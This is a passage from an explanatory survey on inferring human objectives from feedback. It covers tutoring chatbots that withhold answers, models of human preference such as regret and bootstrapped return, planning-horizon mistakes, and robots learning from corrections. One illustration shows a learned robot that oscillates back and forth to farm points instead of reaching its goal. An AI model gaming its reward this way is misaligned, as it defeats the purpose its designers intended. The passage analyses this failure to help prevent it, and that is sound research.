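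Experienced teachers compared complete conversations without knowing which model had produced them. Counting ties as half, they preferred PEARL to its untrained version in 66% of comparisons, but to GPT-5.1 in only 43%. Their judgments presumably reflect the purpose of a withheld answer better than a score based on the next reply does. Still, a teacher's approval is not evidence that a student learned. Chang and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated student, although it keeps a record of mastered skills, covers only short interactions and not long-term learning.

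### Students who do not play along

A tutor's question can help only if the student responds. PEARL's simulated students can go off task, but EDUARDO instructs its simulated student to let the teacher guide it, and reminds it that it will face a test and that it is best to collaborate.

In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined how far real students take up a tutor's *scaffolding*, which is temporary support, such as hints and guiding questions, that helps a student do what she can't yet do alone. They had a language model read more than 9,000 chats and rate this from −1, if the student always set her own direction, to +1, if she always followed the tutor's.

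Average uptake was between 0.59 and 0.80 in four datasets that researchers use to develop and evaluate tutors. It was only 0.36 and 0.30 for two of three chatbots that real students used and that were instructed to scaffold. The third reached 0.68, but its dataset consists of selected examples of effective use. Uptake was close to zero for two chatbots without such instructions. In the real chats, more scaffolding was weakly correlated with more uptake (0.35 for the chatbots instructed to scaffold). Human raters agreed with about 79% of the model's uptake ratings, so the exact averages are uncertain, but the gap between 0.3 and 0.8 is large.

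A plan to hold back an answer needs the student's cooperation. In the invented example, suppose a student who leaves after the question about the gate has a 0.20 chance of solving a new problem. If she stays with probability q, withholding is worth 0.70q + 0.20(1 − q) and telling is worth 0.30, so withholding is better only if q is above 0.2. A harder question, a more tired student or a smaller benefit would raise that threshold. Training with a student who always stays does not reward a tutor for learning when the threshold matters.

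Neagu and colleagues add that a student who ignores the scaffolding isn't necessarily harming her learning. She may know exactly what information she is missing, or she may have already spent hours on the problem and need a direct answer. In such cases, the tutor and student have different objectives, and neither has misread a plan. A benchmark that always rewards scaffolding will still score the tutor's persistence as good teaching.

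### Evidence from human students

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutors based on language models. Of these, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 10 measured whether people had learned anything. One of those 10 tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material.

The dog yard experiment tests withholding the answer fairly directly. Asher and colleagues recruited 400 adults who couldn't yet set up this kind of equation and gave them three practice problems. After each attempt, participants saw the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, or both plus an explanation of their own mistake, or they talked to the tutor that asked questions. That tutor revealed the answer only if the learner had not found it after six replies.

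Learners who talked to the tutor corrected 64% of their mistakes during the conversation. On harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 standard deviations) higher than those who had read explanations. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), although the researchers had predicted no benefit. The tutored learners did no better on two questions that went beyond what they had practised. They also spent 13.3 minutes on the practice problems, while the others spent about 7, so some of the benefit may come from the extra practice. The final test took place in the same session, so this study too provides little evidence about tutoring moves whose benefits appear later.

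Learners' opinions don't reliably show whether withholding the answer worked. *The Effortless Trap* (2026) cites an earlier finding that students in demanding classes learned more but thought they were learning less. In Asher and colleagues' study, however, participants who had talked to the tutor found the session less frustrating and thought it had prepared them better. They usually reached the right answer eventually, and those who corrected more of their mistakes also reported less frustration. A student whose tutor never lets her reach the answer might rate the session very differently.

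Longer trials have been less encouraging. Asher and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, a tutor that guides students instead of giving answers. Students used it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and the effect on test scores was 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. In another experiment, high-school students used a tutor that offered hints instead of answers. They avoided the harm that an unrestricted chatbot did to others, but learned no more than students who practised with a textbook and notes.

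A tutor also has to stop holding back at some point. Ahtisham and colleagues analysed 1,260 sessions in which chemistry students worked with a tutor that was not allowed to solve the problem. Asking questions helped most when a student first got stuck, and the benefit shrank with every further turn. When one of the tutor's prepared questions had failed, repeating it led to a correct reply in 28.1% of cases, compared with 39.8% for addressing the student's mistake. These responses were not assigned at random, so the students who got them may have differed. The measure also counts only whether the next reply was completely correct, so a repeated question that took two more turns to work would have counted as a failure.

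Hou and colleagues built this kind of stopping point into a programming tutor. The tutor starts with a question and gives more help each time the learner fails to use the help already offered. As soon as the learner uses it, the tutor returns to the lightest help. After a fixed number of attempts, it reveals the answer to that one decision and moves on. In a study of 131 adults, learners found it less frustrating than a tutor that only asked questions. It also revealed the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen instead of one in six.

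An observer needs to know what came before a turn from such a tutor to interpret it. The same hint can be the tutor's second attempt to help or a return to lighter support, and the tutor's objective alone doesn't determine which. An observer who treats the turns as conditionally independent would take a sudden answer as a sign that the tutor prefers giving answers, even though it was the last step of a plan to avoid giving one. Tracking the number of failed attempts would be enough to correct this mistake.

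Researchers can also train a tutor on a longer timescale if it has a simpler decision to learn. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month trial in high schools by Chung and colleagues (2026), who combined a language-model tutor with reinforcement learning that chose each student's next practice problem. Students who got problems in this adaptive order did better on an unassisted final exam than students who got them in a fixed order. The method learned how to order problems, so the trial doesn't show whether a tutor can learn to hold back an answer to help a student on an exam months later.

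## How much planning a learner should assume

The observer who saw a tutor ask about the gate reached opposite conclusions about the tutor, depending on when they measured success. Every reward learner similarly has to assume how far ahead a person was looking, and it can assume too little planning or too much. This matters because one action can point to different objectives depending on how far ahead the person planned. A learner that judges feedback by its immediate result is still making an assumption, which is that people don't look ahead at all.

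### Three ways to score a clip

Researchers have studied this choice most closely for comparisons between two short clips of a machine's behaviour. The learner needs a model of what a person bases her preference on. In the formulas below, the value of a situation is the most reward the machine can still collect from there:

- *Partial return* is the total reward inside the clip.
- *Regret* is value at the start − (partial return + value at the end). It measures how far the clip fell short of the best behaviour available, so less is better.
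- *Bootstrapped return* is partial return + the value the person expects from the situation at the end.

In an invented example, a robot walks along a corridor of seven tiles with a treasure on tile 7. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for reaching the treasure, so tile 2, which is five steps away, has a value of 5.

| Clip | Partial return | Value at start | Value at end | Regret | Bootstrapped return |
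|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: from tile 2, one step left | −1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| B: from tile 2, two steps right | −2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| C: from tile 6, one step left and one back | −2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 |

Each score ranks a different clip first. Clip A has the best partial return because it is the shortest. Clip B has the least regret because it wastes no steps. Clip C has the highest bootstrapped return because it ends next to the treasure, although the robot also started there.

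Regret and bootstrapped return rank two clips identically if the clips start in the same place and the person's expectations are correct. Corrections usually involve a shared starting point, since every push the person could have given starts from the robot's current position. For corrections, the main difference between scores is therefore whether they include the future. Partial return, like near-sighted scoring, leaves it out.

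### Which score fits people

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, tested the partial return and regret models of preference on people. Participants learned a game in which a delivery van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep, and pays a small amount for each move. They then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had not understood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 participants.

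Regret predicted the choices better than partial return did. The average prediction error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual choice, was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%, so neither model predicted individual choices well. Regret did better because, among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that left the van better placed.

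The regret model also had an advantage when the two models were used to learn objectives. Both led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more choices, but with only 18 to 90, the regret model did so more often. The experiment's design favoured partial return. Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of choices solely to improve partial return's results, and without that batch, the van trained with partial return drove worse than one that moved at random. They had also made the best route hard to find, which put the regret model at a disadvantage because it assumes that people can recognise good decisions.

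One of their illustrations resembles instrumentally bad feedback. In one clip, a car speeds towards a wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. Partial return favours the first clip because only the second car has been damaged so far.

### When advantage passes for reward

Many learners assume that people choose by partial return. If people actually choose by regret, the numbers such a learner assigns to actions approximate the optimal advantage rather than rewards. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a situation and negative for the others. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* examines what happens when the learner treats these numbers as rewards.

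When the advantages are exact, the mistake is harmless. In the corridor, a step right has an advantage of 0 and a step left has an advantage of −2, so a robot that maximises the total walks straight to the treasure, as it would with the true rewards. The paper proves that the best behaviour stays the same whenever the best action in every situation scores zero. In its simulations, the machine learned faster than with the true rewards, because each number already included the action's later effects.

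But learned numbers are rarely exact. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the learner can't infer the constant from people's choices. Suppose the learner's numbers are all 1.5 too high. A step to the right then scores 1.5 and a step to the left scores −0.5, so the robot gains a point every time it goes back and forth, and it never collects the treasure. This is the same problem as with the dog that never enters the house. If the numbers are far too low, every extra step is a loss, and the robot will take the quickest way to end the task, even a bad one.

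The paper describes two ways to reduce the problem. Researchers can include clips that continue after the task has ended, when every step earns zero. This pushes the constant towards its correct value. The machine can also take the highest-scoring action in each situation without adding up scores, so the constant has no effect.

Under this second approach, a common way of training chatbots may be less near-sighted than it seems. Developers often learn a score from people's choices between single replies, then optimise each reply as if the conversation ended there. If those people had the rest of the conversation in mind, their choices already take it into account. Someone who knew that the five-page bus briefing was about to be cut could prefer it to a shorter draft, and a model trained to produce the preferred reply would then behave correctly.

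A learner that assumes too little planning can therefore still behave well when the people it learns from have looked ahead, but only in the circumstances they had in mind. If someone blocks the corridor at tile 5 and opens a way round on the left, a robot following the learned numbers will still go to the right. If it knew the true rewards, it could work out the new route.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

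People can also be wrong about what will happen next. Suppose a person believes that the corridor is circular, so that a robot leaving tile 1 on the left comes out on tile 7. She then thinks tile 1 is one step from the treasure and has a value of 9. The bootstrapped return of clip A rises to 8, while clip B still has 5, so she prefers A. A learner that assumes she compares clips by regret, and knows the real layout, can explain her preference only by inferring that she wants the robot at the left-hand end.

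In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) avoid this error by having the learner estimate rewards and expected values separately. The learner can tell them apart because a tile's reward counts whenever the robot visits it, while its expected value counts only if the clip ends there. If she liked tile 1 for itself, she would also favour clips that pass through it and end somewhere else.

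This provably works under two main assumptions. The person's long-run preferences must fit some reward function, and she must prefer one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after the first to the one she imagines after the second. Any combination of rewards and values that explains all her choices then contains rewards that match what she wants, even if the future she imagines is unrealistic, as long as she imagines that the effects of any one clip eventually fade.

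The following table gives their conclusions about which learners would recover the right objective from unlimited data on people's choices. The conclusions for people who choose by regret assume that the learner knows how the environment works.

| People choose by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
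| Regret | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the most robust assumption because it includes partial return as a special case, in which every expected value is zero. The learner can estimate from people's choices whether they look ahead, so it doesn't have to decide this in advance.

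For the grocery bag, this would be a compromise between near-sighted and far-sighted scoring. The learner could attribute the appeal of the first push to what the person expected to do next, without assuming she would do it perfectly. But it would need data on what follows the push. If every clip contains only one step, a reward for taking the step and an expected value for where it leads can produce identical choices, so the data can't distinguish them.

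The method also needs a lot of data. Marklund and Van Roy simulated two people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-tile grid. One of them believed that the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. The learner recovered the same objective from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was considerably slower when the expected values were larger, and faster when both clips in each pair ended on the same tile, because the expected values then cancelled out. Someone correcting a robot makes only a few pushes, so a learner with only that data will still need to assume something about how people plan.

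### When the learner assumes too much foresight

Chan and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, assuming too much planning. A simulated person can go to a reward at the bottom of a grid or a better one at the top, but she looks at most four steps ahead and notices only the one at the bottom. A learner that assumes full foresight concludes that the top reward can't be much better, since she would otherwise have gone there. Across their simulations, learning suffered much more when the learner had the wrong model of the person than when it knew about the person's biases.

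The limit that Hong and colleagues proved for a wrong planning horizon is easier to interpret after a little algebra. A discount factor of γ corresponds roughly to looking 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, so 0.9 means 10 steps and 0.95 means 20. Their limit on the mismatch between assumed and real behaviour then becomes

mismatch ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |assumed steps − true steps|.

The limit is the same whether the learner assumes too much planning or too little, so it doesn't indicate which way to lean. It is also loose, since with four actions and rewards of at most 1, a one-step error allows a mismatch of up to 8. The mismatch that misled the near-sighted learner in the bag example was only 0.62.

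Their experiment with real players is more encouraging. Ten people tried to land a spacecraft in a game, and often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. As the researchers gradually changed the learner's model of the players from perfect play to the way they really played, the inferred objective became steadily more accurate. No small error in the model caused a large error in the inferred objective.

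### Why a literal reading can be safer

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) distinguish a *literal* person, who just does the task well, from a *pedagogic* person, who chooses behaviour that will inform the robot. A robot can interpret a person as either, and they ask whether it is worse to mistake a literal person for a pedagogic one or the reverse.

In their example, a person walks to a destination, and the robot has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person takes the grass or the pavement with equal probability, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, becomes 67% sure that the grass is forbidden. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is teaching, becomes certain. If she was teaching,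 the literal robot's conclusion is correct but too weak, but if she wasn't, the pedagogic robot may be certain of something false.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same goal. If U is how well a pair does, then

U(pedagogic person, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(pedagogic person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, literal robot) ≥ U(literal person, pedagogic robot).

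The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person adjusts her behaviour to help a literal robot, so the robot does at least as well with her as with a literal person. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So taking a teacher literally is never worse than looking for lessons in the behaviour of someone who isn't teaching.

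They also tested this on recordings of 60 people moving through grids with coloured tiles. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible objectives. Half the instructions mentioned only the participant's own score. The others added that a learner would watch and that the learner's points would count as a bonus. As predicted, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic robot, although this difference could be due to chance.

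Part of the explanation is that people don't all teach in the same way. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching group. In a simulation with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate in that simulation, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

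Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict behaviour better and still be worse for inferring objectives. It may be more accurate on behaviour that already makes the objective clear but less accurate on ambiguous behaviour.

In the experiments, the literal robot scored every step by its Q-value, so it assumed that people planned their route through the grid, but not that they were trying to teach it. These results therefore don't favour near-sighted scoring. They support more caution about assuming that people plan to influence what a learner believes, such as by deliberately exaggerating, than about assuming that they plan to change where the objects are.

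### The two mistakes with the grocery bag

The proof does not apply to the grocery bag example, because it assumes that the person changes her behaviour to help the literal robot. Someone who squeezes a bag while moving it is not trying to inform anybody, and her planning can make a near-sighted learner do worse.

The table gives a direct comparison for the earlier example, which has a careful person and two turns. It shows how far the log-odds move towards the truth in an average episode. A minus sign means the learner becomes more confident of the wrong answer.

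| The careful person | Near-sighted learner | Far-sighted learner |
|---|---|---|
| Judges each push by its immediate result | +0.86 | +0.14 |
| Plans both pushes | −0.36 | +0.26 |

Here, a learner that wrongly assumes the person is planning still learns the right objective, but at about a sixth of the speed of the correct model, while one that wrongly assumes she isn't planning learns the wrong objective. If the person is careless, both learners move towards the right objective, because she makes the same choices with the same probabilities whether or not she plans.

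The far-sighted learner is safe here only because its data include the second turn. If the data contain only first turns and the careful person does not plan, its log-odds move the wrong way by 0.25 each time. She often does nothing because she doesn't want to squeeze the bag, but the learner's model predicts that a careful person would start moving the arms at once, so her hesitation counts as evidence that she is careless. The near-sighted learner does even worse on the first turns of someone who plans, where its log-odds move the wrong way by 0.60 each time, so either assumption can be dangerous when records stop early.

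### Why almost any feedback can fit almost any objective

Allowing every possible plan would not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call whatever turns a person's objective into behaviour a *planner*. They show that any objective fits any behaviour if the learner may choose a suitable planner. For the person with the bag, all of these explanations would fit perfectly, however long the learner watched her:

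- She follows a fixed habit and wants nothing in particular.
- She looks only at the present push, and she wants exactly the pushes she makes.
- She looks only at the present push, always picks what she likes least, and wants the opposite of what she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Each explanation in the list needs little more than a record of what she does, so it is about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her goals and limitations needs a longer program. Reversing both her goals and her planner gives an explanation about as short as the realistic one, but it recommends the opposite of what she wants.

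Staged feedback creates a milder version of this problem. If a person leaves the bag squeezed and the learner assumes no limit on how long her plan may run, it can always suppose that she meant to fix the bag later, so it need never count the squeezed bag as evidence that she doesn't care. The far-sighted learner in the example avoids this because it knows there are only two turns. A learner can learn from assuming a plan only if it also has some idea of when the plan should be finished.

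A learner therefore needs assumptions that it can't get from the behaviour itself. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to make very few. They assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that she is close to optimal or that the learner already knows what she wants in some of the tasks. Learning how she plans could give better results than assuming the wrong bias, but they had to represent her planning with a neural network, and the loss from its inaccuracy outweighed the gain.

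A robot that learns from corrections could still benefit from knowing the objective in some tasks. It could ask its owner to guide it to an agreed place and observe how much temporary damage she accepts on the way. This would give it some evidence of how she plans before it has to infer an unknown goal.

### Inferring the horizon as well

If the possible horizons are limited in advance, a learner can treat the horizon as another unknown and estimate it along with the objective. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) applies this to advice, using the example of an expert helping a beginner choose mushrooms. An expert thinking only of the current patch may say "take that one", or exaggerate and call spotted mushrooms delicious because the best one there happens to have spots. If the expert is thinking of many future patches, they give descriptions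 that are true in general.

A listener who overestimates how far ahead the expert is thinking takes the remark about spots as a general rule. In the simulations, such a listener chose worse mushrooms in future patches than one who took every remark literally. Sumers and colleagues then gave the listener six possible horizons, from one patch to ten, and had it infer the horizon and the rewards together. This listener drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the losses from assuming the wrong horizon. The experts were simulated, so the study doesn't show whether real advice reveals a horizon this clearly.

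The horizon here is how widely a remark is meant to apply, not how long a plan runs within one task. The user who wrote "put everything in, never mind the length" was looking ahead to her next request, but her remark applied only to the current draft. A learner that assumes a long plan should not also assume that each step expresses a lasting preference.

In the bag example, suppose the learner starts out thinking the person is equally likely to plan both pushes or to judge each one separately. After one episode with both pushes, it is 51% sure that she is careful, so it has learned almost nothing. After five such episodes, it is 89% sure that she plans and 79% sure that she is careful, compared with 88% for the far-sighted learner. Being uncertain about the horizon makes learning somewhat slower but protects against the worst error in this example.

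Considering every objective with every horizon also takes more computation. This matters for a robot that must respond during a push, although it could do some of the computation beforehand, as Li and colleagues' sequence learner does.

### Ignoring corrections that nothing seems to explain

A learner can also reduce the influence of feedback that it doesn't understand, using the reliability estimates from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The full calculation is too slow to run during a task, so the robot uses a shortcut. It compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the path's features in the same way:

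confidence ∝ 1 / (size of the actual push² − size of the gentlest push²).

If someone pushes the robot mostly sideways and the cup moves slightly closer to the table, a gentler downward push would have changed the cup's distance from the table just as much. The robot's confidence is then low, since the person was probably trying to change something it has no feature for. The robot uses earlier pushes with known goals to convert this confidence into a probability that its features can explain the correction. It changes its weights less when that probability is low.

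This method would not normally discard the first push on the grocery bag. The push moves one arm straight forward, and no gentler push would produce the same progress and the same gap. The robot would therefore have high confidence in the push and learn that the gap is acceptable, because the shortcut measures how efficiently she achieved the result, not whether she would want to keep it.

The full calculation does account for how good the result is, but it would also take the squeeze at face value and discard only steps like the detour round the cupboard. A near-sighted robot with this safeguard therefore discards some of the feedback that is part of a plan and confidently misreads the rest.

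Discarding the feedback is the less harmful of these two errors. If the learner ignored the first push on the bag and kept the second, then after one episode it would assign a 58% probability to the person being careful, close to the far-sighted learner's 60%. After five episodes the probability would be 82%. Ignoring the first push loses little because the second contains most of the evidence about how much she minds the gap.

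The paper suggests that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain and carry on with its original task. But if the robot returned the first arm to its old path, it would undo the first half of her plan before she could begin the second. The robot can leave its beliefs unchanged, but it should still treat the push as an instruction and keep the arm where she put it.

### Asking the person

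The same paper suggests that a robot working with someone could stop and ask for clarification when none of its objectives explains what she did. This signal is unreliable for staged feedback, and it would not lead the robot to ask after the first push on the bag.

A more useful signal would be disagreement between learners with different planning horizons, as when the near-sighted and far-sighted learners drew different conclusions from that push. The robot could then ask, "Are you finished?" If she says yes, the robot should judge the push by its final result, the squeezed bag. If she says no, it should wait for her to finish. She doesn't have to describe her objective to answer, and the robot doesn't need a feature for everything she cares about.

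Comparisons can avoid the question of horizons. Expected values cancel when two clips end in the same situation, so the robot could show her two ways of moving the bag that both end with the arms in the right place. In one, the arms move together, and in the other, one arm goes first and briefly squeezes the bag. Her choice would show whether she minds the squeeze itself. But the robot would choose these clips only if it already treated squeezing as something that may matter.

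Every question interrupts someone whose hands may be full and who may not have decided what to do next. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier for people to teach, and they suspect that simpler robots might be easier. Someone who knows that a robot will judge only the finished result can squeeze the bag without worrying about what the robot is learning. The robot could also save its questions for cases where the answer would change what it does before the next push. If it would hold the arms still whatever the answer, it can wait a few seconds and see whether the person reaches for the other arm.
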